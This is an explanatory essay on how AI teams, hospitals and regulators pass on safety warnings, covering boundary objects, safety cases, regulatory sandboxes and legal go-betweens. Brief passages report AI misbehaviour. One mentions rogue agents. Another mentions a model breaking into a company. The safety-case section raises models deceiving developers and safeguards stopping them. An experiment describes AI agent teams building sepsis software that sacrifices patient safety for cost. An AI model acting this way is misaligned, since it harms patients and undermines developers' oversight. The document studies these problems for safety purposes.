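The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to find their causes. Federal law keeps its conclusions out of suits for damages, though lawyers can use many of the facts its investigators collect. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove fault themselves.

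NASA's scheme wouldn't have protected Cruise, because a car had already injured someone. It would suit the near misses that precede accidents, such as a call handler spotting the oxygen customer's message with a minute to spare. AI developers would need an equivalent of NASA that they all trusted. Their incidents are also harder to share, since a description of how a model broke into a company may help someone repeat it. Pilots also have a motive that a software company's staff lack, because they are on board if the plane crashes.

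### Whether lawsuits make companies safer or quieter

People who want companies to face more legal exposure argue that companies seldom volunteer damaging information. Cruise told NHTSA about the dragging in writing only after the DMV had suspended its permit and GM had pressed for a fuller report. Lawsuits also reveal facts that safety reviewers weren't looking for. Mira Murati's account of how OpenAI handled a safety review came from a trial about something else, and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may yet establish who decided not to call the police. In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that hospitals learned from malpractice suits about errors their own reporting systems had missed. She also found that hospitals had become more open with patients while still under the threat of lawsuits.

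Critics reply that the most candid company supplies the evidence against itself. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI cited its own admissions about rogue agents. A competitor that had kept similar incidents quiet would have given them less to quote. If lawyers at other companies therefore advise against disclosure, the public will get fewer reports like Anthropic's, and engineers will repeat other companies' mistakes.

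Candour doesn't always cost a company more, however. From 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals told patients about medical errors and offered compensation where the hospitals were at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may explain only part of the drop, but the hospitals did not face the surge in claims that a cautious lawyer might have predicted.

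The two sides are partly talking about different records. Aviation protects a pilot's voluntary report of a mistake that hurt nobody, and Cruise paid its fines for leaving an injury out of a compulsory report. A legal system can protect voluntary reports and also penalise omissions from compulsory ones. The electricity supplier could promise not to discipline handlers for reporting honest near misses, and still have to give a hospitalised customer's family the full log of the conversation.

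## Shared documents and go-betweens, and whether they help

If the electricity supplier's forms had included a place to write "60 conversations open", the call handler's warning might have reached the engineers before a customer ended up in hospital. Researchers have designed documents and software to help AI teams pass on such warnings, often starting from Star and Griesemer's idea of the boundary object. Others have studied the people who carry warnings between professions. One of the fullest accounts of a shared document in use comes from an office that approves aircraft repairs.

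### The repair record

*Achieving Safety* (Lutters and Ackerman, 2002) describes the technical support office of an unnamed American aircraft manufacturer. Airlines contact the office when they find damage that the repair manuals don't cover. Lutters observed the work for thirteen months, followed twenty requests through the office and conducted more than eighty interviews.

The study focuses on two groups. The Structures engineers dealt with the airlines, and their bonuses depended partly on speed. The Stress analysts calculated whether each repair would be strong enough, and the company kept them away from the airlines so they could judge impartially. The two groups often clashed, but they worked in the same electronic file, which held the airline's request, the analysis, the answer and any approval from the Federal Aviation Administration.

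In one case, a jet had a damaged door over its auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground. The airline wanted to fit a door from a similar model for ten days. A stress analyst called Kai compared the drawings and saw that the replacement lacked an air intake. The official procedure was to reassign the file to another department, but Kai walked down the hall to ask a specialist. The specialist concluded that the door wouldn't interfere with the power unit's machinery but would make the unit unsafe to run. Kai approved the door on condition that the airline put the unit out of use, and the airline had its answer by a quarter past two. Kai's supervisor then edited the file to look as if everyone had followed the official procedure.

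In another case, a plate at the base of an aircraft's tail had eleven fasteners, although the drawings showed thirteen. The airline asked whether a replacement could also have eleven. The analyst, Samir, skipped the usual strength calculations because the old plate had lasted thirty years. Lutters and Ackerman believe he also relied on something that wasn't in the file, his trust that this airline's mechanics would have found and reported any problem. When a different airline found a crack in the same part and asked to keep flying, Samir allowed only a temporary repair and predicted that the airline would put off ordering the new part.

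The engineers therefore read each file with the airline's habits in mind. They knew which airlines labelled every request an emergency and which had careful mechanics. They kept these opinions out of the file, partly because it was an audit trail that could cause legal trouble. Kai wanted someone to talk the mechanics through the door's measurements, but a written instruction would have implied that they weren't competent.

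This causes problems later, because engineers constantly search old files for repairs they can reuse. They find the conclusion without the judgement about the airline that supported it. As a small remedy, Lutters and Ackerman suggest recording the airline's circumstances at the time and letting the reader draw the inferences.

The file also depended on arrangements that a company can't get by copying a form. The two groups sat next to each other, a supervisor checked every analysis, and for major repairs a senior engineer who also reported to the regulator checked it again. Lutters and Ackerman describe how the staff achieved what they regarded as safety, but don't compare accident rates with and without the file. Samir's thirty years without a failure on one aircraft is also weaker evidence than it sounds, for the same reason that the shuttle's 24 safe flights were.

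### Three criticisms of the idea

In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), Star complained that many readers had kept only one part of her definition, that different groups can interpret the object differently. She had also meant that the groups use the object to get work done together, and that they move back and forth between a loose shared version and precise versions of their own. Without those conditions, anything ambiguous would count as a boundary object, including a badly drafted clause. Wang's description of "AI safety" as a boundary object is open to this complaint unless one can point to the joint work that the phrase makes possible.

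Lee (2007) objected in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* that most standard examples of boundary objects, such as forms and maps, presuppose some agreed format. The collectors at the Berkeley museum, for instance, already had Grinnell's exact instructions. Lee spent a year with a newly formed team that was designing a travelling exhibition and had no established routine. She uses "boundary negotiating artifacts" for the things, often partial or provisional, that people make in that situation to work out who does what and to challenge arrangements that others took for granted. Most AI launches probably resemble the exhibition more than the repair office, because the teams are new and the forms change every year.

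Lee also discusses an earlier study of a factory that made semiconductor equipment. The engineers understood their own drawings, but the workers who assembled the machines found them too abstract. The two groups cleared up misunderstandings by talking them through or by pointing to something tangible. In Lee's reading, the drawings weren't boundary objects, because a boundary object by definition meets each group's need for information. That reading is consistent, but the concept can't help a manager choose a document beforehand if a document counts as a boundary object only once it has worked.

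Huvila (2011), in *The Politics of Boundary Objects*, used archaeological reports to argue that making a shared document is an exercise of power, because the people who write it set the terms in which everyone else has to work. At the electricity supplier, whoever designed the risk form without a box for doubt kept doubt from reaching the director, without anyone having to overrule an engineer.

### A tool for finding problems early

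Several research groups have designed boundary objects for AI teams. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a web tool for handing developers' plans to colleagues who don't write code. The developer fills in eight blocks, one for each stage of building and running the system. A product manager or designer then reviews them using a checklist for each stage. In the full version, a language model also invents people whom the system might affect, so that the reviewer can consider the plan from their point of view.

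Eighteen people with experience of AI products tested it in six teams of strangers, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developers wrote plans for three imaginary products based on real AI incidents, and their two teammates reviewed the plans separately, using a different tool for each plan. They had about fifteen minutes per plan.

| Tool | Problems found per reviewer | Likelihood of the harm (median, out of 4) |
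|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with a worksheet on harms | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO, checklists only | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO, checklists and invented people | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Two of the researchers rated how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which tool the reviewer had used. They rated the harms found with AI LEGO as more likely but no more severe.

This test is better than most for such tools because it includes a comparison and blind ratings. But a tool with more questions will usually produce more answers, and nobody had to do anything with the longer lists. The developers never replied to them, the teammates never met, and no team included a lawyer. Since the products came from real incidents, a stricter test would have measured how often reviewers predicted what had gone wrong.

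One designer worried that without research of her own, she wouldn't know "the truth or the priority" of the harms the invented people suggested. Wu and colleagues agree that invented people can't replace real ones. A language model could easily generate an electricity customer with an oxygen machine, but it would be less likely to produce the detail that such customers write "the machine has stopped", which any of the supplier's call handlers could have told the team.

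### Drawing charts with lawyers

For *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), Mansi, Kim and colleagues worked with two lawyers for two years on a way to explain legal risk to the people who build and use medical AI. Lawyers dislike giving opinions without preparation, so the team sent eight other lawyers an invented case each, asked for a written memo, and then interviewed them briefly. In one case, a doctor uses an AI tool to translate a message to a patient. The tool is supposed to remove private health details before sending the text to an outside company's model, but it doesn't.

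The team turned the memos into flowcharts of the questions a lawyer would ask. One of the first is whether the hospital requires the doctor to use the tool, because doctors are legally expected to do more checking if they chose the tool themselves. Another chart showed who could affect whom. Patients would be most likely to sue the doctor, whom they meet face to face, but the hospital has the most power to prevent harm because it chooses the tool and writes the contract.

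The final chart lists precautions a hospital can take at each stage, from before it buys the tool to daily use. For example, the hospital can use the contract to require the developer to measure errors by how much they could harm a patient's health. A mistranslated dose would then count as a worse error than an awkwardly translated greeting. This translates a legal idea well into something an engineer can build. The hospital can also ask doctors to help design the error reports, since they will see new kinds of error first.

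The charts also support Huvila's point. Mansi and colleagues listed the precautions from the hospital's point of view because the hospital had the most influence. Its main reasons to act were to protect its doctors from lawsuits and to avoid wasting money on a tool they wouldn't use. Patients' claims would probably fail because they would have difficulty proving a legally recognised injury, and the lawyers' main advice to them was to refuse the tool. Mansi and colleagues state that the precautions cover only legally recognised harms. The study had no comparison group, and no hospital has reported using the charts, so it shows that lawyers and designers can make such a document together but not what happens when a hospital adopts it.

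### Negotiating in a regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company develops or tests a new system with guidance from a public authority. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one for AI. Two papers from overlapping groups in Luxembourg use Lee's idea of negotiating artifacts to treat these sandboxes as places to work out what the Act's vague words mean.

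In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that when an authority helps a company decide what a word such as "appropriate" requires of its product, and records the decision in a report, others can learn from it. The lesson may eventually change the standards or the law. They conclude that some legal uncertainty is necessary for this learning and that settling questions too early would cut it short, though they still regard legal certainty as the long-term aim.

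The hospital's infection alert shows why this view is attractive. If the EU had fixed a minimum sensitivity of 95 per cent, the maker would have met it and stopped looking for problems. In a sandbox, the authority could ask who checks the alerts at night. But while the company and the authority are learning, the risk falls on patients, who have no part in the negotiation. Companies could also learn which countries' authorities ask the fewest questions, and the European Parliament has warned that some may deliberately choose the less strict sandboxes.

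Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, built software for such negotiations. It helps users choose tests from a catalogue, runs them, displays the results on a shared dashboard and drafts a report. They say a shared dashboard isn't enough without discussion. For example, 99 per cent accuracy in detecting objects may be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for a driverless car that has to detect pedestrians.

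They presented the idea and then two prototypes at public events and a workshop.

| Version | Audience | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 10 people at a technology conference | Only the technical people really understood it |
| First prototype | 40 at an AI festival, 60 at a workshop with regulators and others | Still too technical, and some companies would need only simple checks |
| Second prototype, with checklists and a form for describing the system | 30 at a conference session, 40 in individual demonstrations | Well received by technical and non-technical people |

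The first two reactions are more informative, because people who see a demonstration at a conference tend to be polite. The tool was intended as common ground, but it started as an engineers' tool and changed only after two rounds of complaints. Landa-Oregi and colleagues didn't compare it with an ordinary spreadsheet and a meeting. Nobody has yet used it in a working sandbox, and they leave that test for later.

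### Safety cases as a trading zone

A safety case is a more ambitious shared document, because it has to connect every claim about a system's safety to evidence. Some AI safety researchers hope it could be to their field what the radar equipment was to Galison's physicists and engineers. A theorist would read a safety case as a list of things nobody yet understands, an engineer at an AI company as a set of tests to run, and a regulator as something to require by law and check. They could cooperate on it without first agreeing on a theory of AI.

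*Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal by Clymer and colleagues, shows how such a document could separate a company's arguments. The company might argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop the model if it tried, or that the model can be trusted not to try. Each argument requires different evidence, so a critic can attack one without rejecting the rest. METR did something similar with Anthropic's risk report, accepting the rating but giving the safeguards much less credit than Anthropic did.

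The comparison with radar is weaker on the science. Schwinger could give the engineers simple equivalent circuits because the equations behind them were correct. Nuclear engineers also have calculations they can rely on. The American regulator expects a new reactor design to have a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year, and engineers can estimate that figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate of the chance that a model will deceive its developers. Without one, an AI regulator has to judge a company's argument by how convincing it sounds, and the company knows far more about the system.

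Safety cases have also failed in fields with better science. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft had a recent safety case that should have identified the danger. The manufacturer wrote it, a defence ministry team managed the work, and an outside company acted as independent adviser. The shared document allowed each of the three to rely on the others' care. About 40 per cent of the hazards were still marked "open" when the manufacturer handed the work over. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years.

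The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that one reason for such failures is that people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She also found that most writing on safety cases explained how to prepare them or gave opinions about them, without evaluating whether they worked. One remedy is to pay somebody to write the opposing case. For a trading zone between an AI company and a regulator to work, the regulator would need its own researchers, access to the model, and the right to send the safety case back.

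### The go-betweens and their costs

Even a good document needs someone to explain it. At the startup that worked through the AI Act in ninety minutes, the governance officer had spent much longer beforehand making the legal text usable. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) call this sort of effort "bridging work" in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice*. They held interviews and design workshops with 23 people in various jobs at 17 companies.

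Colleagues in different roles understood fairness differently, struggled to apply it to their own product, and disagreed about how to evaluate it. The go-betweens tried to overcome all three problems. In companies that gave fairness little time or money, the go-betweens also "piggybacked" on work colleagues already had to do, such as privacy assessments, or expressed their concerns as the numerical metrics engineers were used to.

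Piggybacking on a privacy assessment gets a concern discussed in a meeting where it otherwise wouldn't come up. But the people who did this worried that it compromised the concern, much as computer scientists compromised the idea of discrimination when they reduced it to the four-fifths ratio. A privacy assessment covers what the company does with personal data, so a reviewer could answer every question in it without considering whether the product treats two groups of customers differently.

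The work is also hard on the go-betweens themselves. Deng and colleagues describe much of it as invisible labour. A manager can see a new feature, but not the conversations that kept a legal term from turning into the wrong specification. The go-between may therefore get no credit at the annual review and be among the first to lose their job in a reorganisation. The nurses at Duke were in a similar position when they worked out how to phone doctors about sepsis. Deng and colleagues relied on volunteers who were already interested in fairness, so their study is better evidence of the strain of the work than of its results.

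#### Legal advice for AI agents

Lawyers who work with product teams, known as product counsel, are professional go-betweens. In a 2026 Stanford Law School interview, *How Agentic AI Is Redefining the Role of the Product Counsel*, Mark Pike, an associate general counsel at Anthropic, described how AI agents are changing the job. Product counsel used to advise a product department that planned launches weeks ahead. At Anthropic, people outside that department now build products too, and their agents can work overnight. The lawyers therefore use their own agents to search the company's code for new products, sometimes before anyone has written a description of them.

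Pike also wants legal advice to be "discoverable", so that the people and agents building a feature can find and follow it. He tells his team that this year's theme is "have your agents talk to my agent". The legal team supplies frameworks and prompts based on the company's list of risks, some of which include instructions to stop and speak to a lawyer. Lawyers still review anything that involves legal guidance before it ships.

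This could prevent the kind of confusion Mira Murati described at OpenAI, because an engineer who can look up the advice doesn't have to take a manager's word for it. But with written advice, as with the chatbot's item 14, a case reaches a lawyer only if the builder or the agent recognises that it fits the description. Advice that many people's agents can read is also harder to keep confidential, so lawyers may write it more cautiously than they would speak.

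Pike doubts that AI can fully replace the trust that lawyers build by meeting people. His team introduced itself to the product staff with a video game it had made, in which the company's crab mascot jumps over gaps on the way to a launch. The interview is one person's account of one legal team, and he created Anthropic's product for lawyers, so he has reason to think well of it. It includes no figures on missed risks or bad launches.

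### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

The clearest experimental result on teamwork and safety comes from teams made up entirely of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, made up of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

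The instructions required the software to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Nobody could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

Most patients the budget could treat, out of 100 = (100,000 − 50,000) ÷ 3,500 ≈ 14

Patients with sepsis = 28

The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money, and teams usually gave safety less weight than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap ranged from 1 to 36 points for the other four models, which are also from Anthropic.

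The researchers then changed how the team worked, running most versions about thirty times with each model.

| Change | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work | Unreliable, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems |
| Group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
| Manager writes a safety specification | Modest and inconsistent |
| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change any file | Worked with three models, uneven with two |
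| Specification and safety lead together | Reliable |

Transcripts of the agents' work suggested a reason for the gap between teams and single agents. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, were less likely to test the whole system, and were less likely to fix the dangers they found. These differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. A safety lead restored the testing and fixing. The specification hardly affected either, and seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious. On a second programming task, recommending news articles, the combination was again the most reliable change, but with one model it closed only part of the gap.

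The experiment is weak evidence that a hospital or an AI company should appoint a safety lead and write a specification. That may still be good advice, and it fits what happened at Uber, where nobody had the job of considering the safeguards together. But all nine agents in the experiment were copies of one model, with the same training and vocabulary, so they didn't have to translate between professions. They also had no bonus or visa at stake and no manager they might offend, and when the safety lead decided to rewrite a colleague's file, the colleague didn't complain to the chief executive.

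The lead could also change any part of the product, while the ethics owners Metcalf and colleagues interviewed mostly lacked that power. If the result carries over to people at all, the authority may matter more than the title. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffuse responsibility partly from research on human bystanders and on the Challenger launch, so the agents' behaviour isn't independent confirmation of that research. The findings apply more directly to companies that let teams of agents write their software.

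### Whether a team should agree on its terms first

Many of these projects assume that people from different professions should first agree on what their words mean. Mansi and Riedl (2024), in *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability*, give a good reason for this. Two legal scholars use "interpretable" for a model whose inner workings a person can follow, and "explainable" for a model whose answers need a separate explanation afterwards. A group of computer scientists uses "interpretable" for the second kind. If a contract required an interpretable model, the lawyer and the engineer could both sign it while expecting different products. Lawyers in another study expected an "explainable" tool to cite sources and relevant facts, which many AI systems can't do.

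Moats and colleagues (2025) argue that disagreement can improve a project because it makes people reconsider the problem they set out to solve. A team that settles its terms on the first day also settles whose version of the problem it will work on. Suppose the electricity supplier's team agrees at once that a vulnerable customer is one who mentions medical equipment. The engineers can start testing that afternoon. If a call handler objects that frightened people don't mention equipment, the meeting will take longer, but the team may discover that it should check the company's records for households with an oxygen machine instead of trying to guess from a message.

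The two views conflict less than they seem to, because some disagreements are about words and others are about the problem itself. The lawyer and the engineer gain nothing by using "interpretable" in two senses, and Mansi and Riedl want shared documents partly to expose such confusions. The call handler's objection sounds like a quibble about a definition, but it is about what the company should build. A chairperson who wants to finish the glossary could easily mistake an objection like that for a disagreement about words.

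Disagreement also helps only if people can safely voice it. A call handler on a temporary contract may accept the definition and say nothing. An early consensus would then be false, but an open debate would mostly reflect the opinions of people who were already confident. No study has compared what similar teams build for the same problem when half of them are asked to agree on terms first.

### What researchers have measured

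Most of the evidence concerns whether people liked a tool, understood a plan better or listed more problems.

| Study | Who took part | Compared with | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutters and Ackerman | Staff of one repair office | Nothing | How people used the record |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 practitioners | Google Docs and a worksheet | Problems listed, ease of use, preference |
| Mansi and colleagues | 10 lawyers | Nothing | No outcome; it produced charts and precautions |
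| Landa-Oregi and colleagues | Audiences of about 180 in total | Nothing | Reactions to a demonstration |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | AI agents | A single agent and other teams | How far the agents' work favoured safety |

None of these studies shows that a shared document or a go-between reduced the number of people harmed by an AI system, and that would be hard to show. Suppose one launch in ten harms somebody and a better document would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 870 launches, half of them with the better document, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Few companies launch that many comparable systems, and fewer would let outsiders decide at random which launches use the better document.

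The electricity supplier could run a smaller test. It could collect forty real warnings from call handlers and send half through its present forms and the other half through a new one, with a go-between to explain them. Someone who knew the original warnings could then read the engineers' specifications and the director's page and count how many still appeared in a form that someone could act on. The supplier could do this in a month, before it extended the chatbot to anyone with an oxygen machine.
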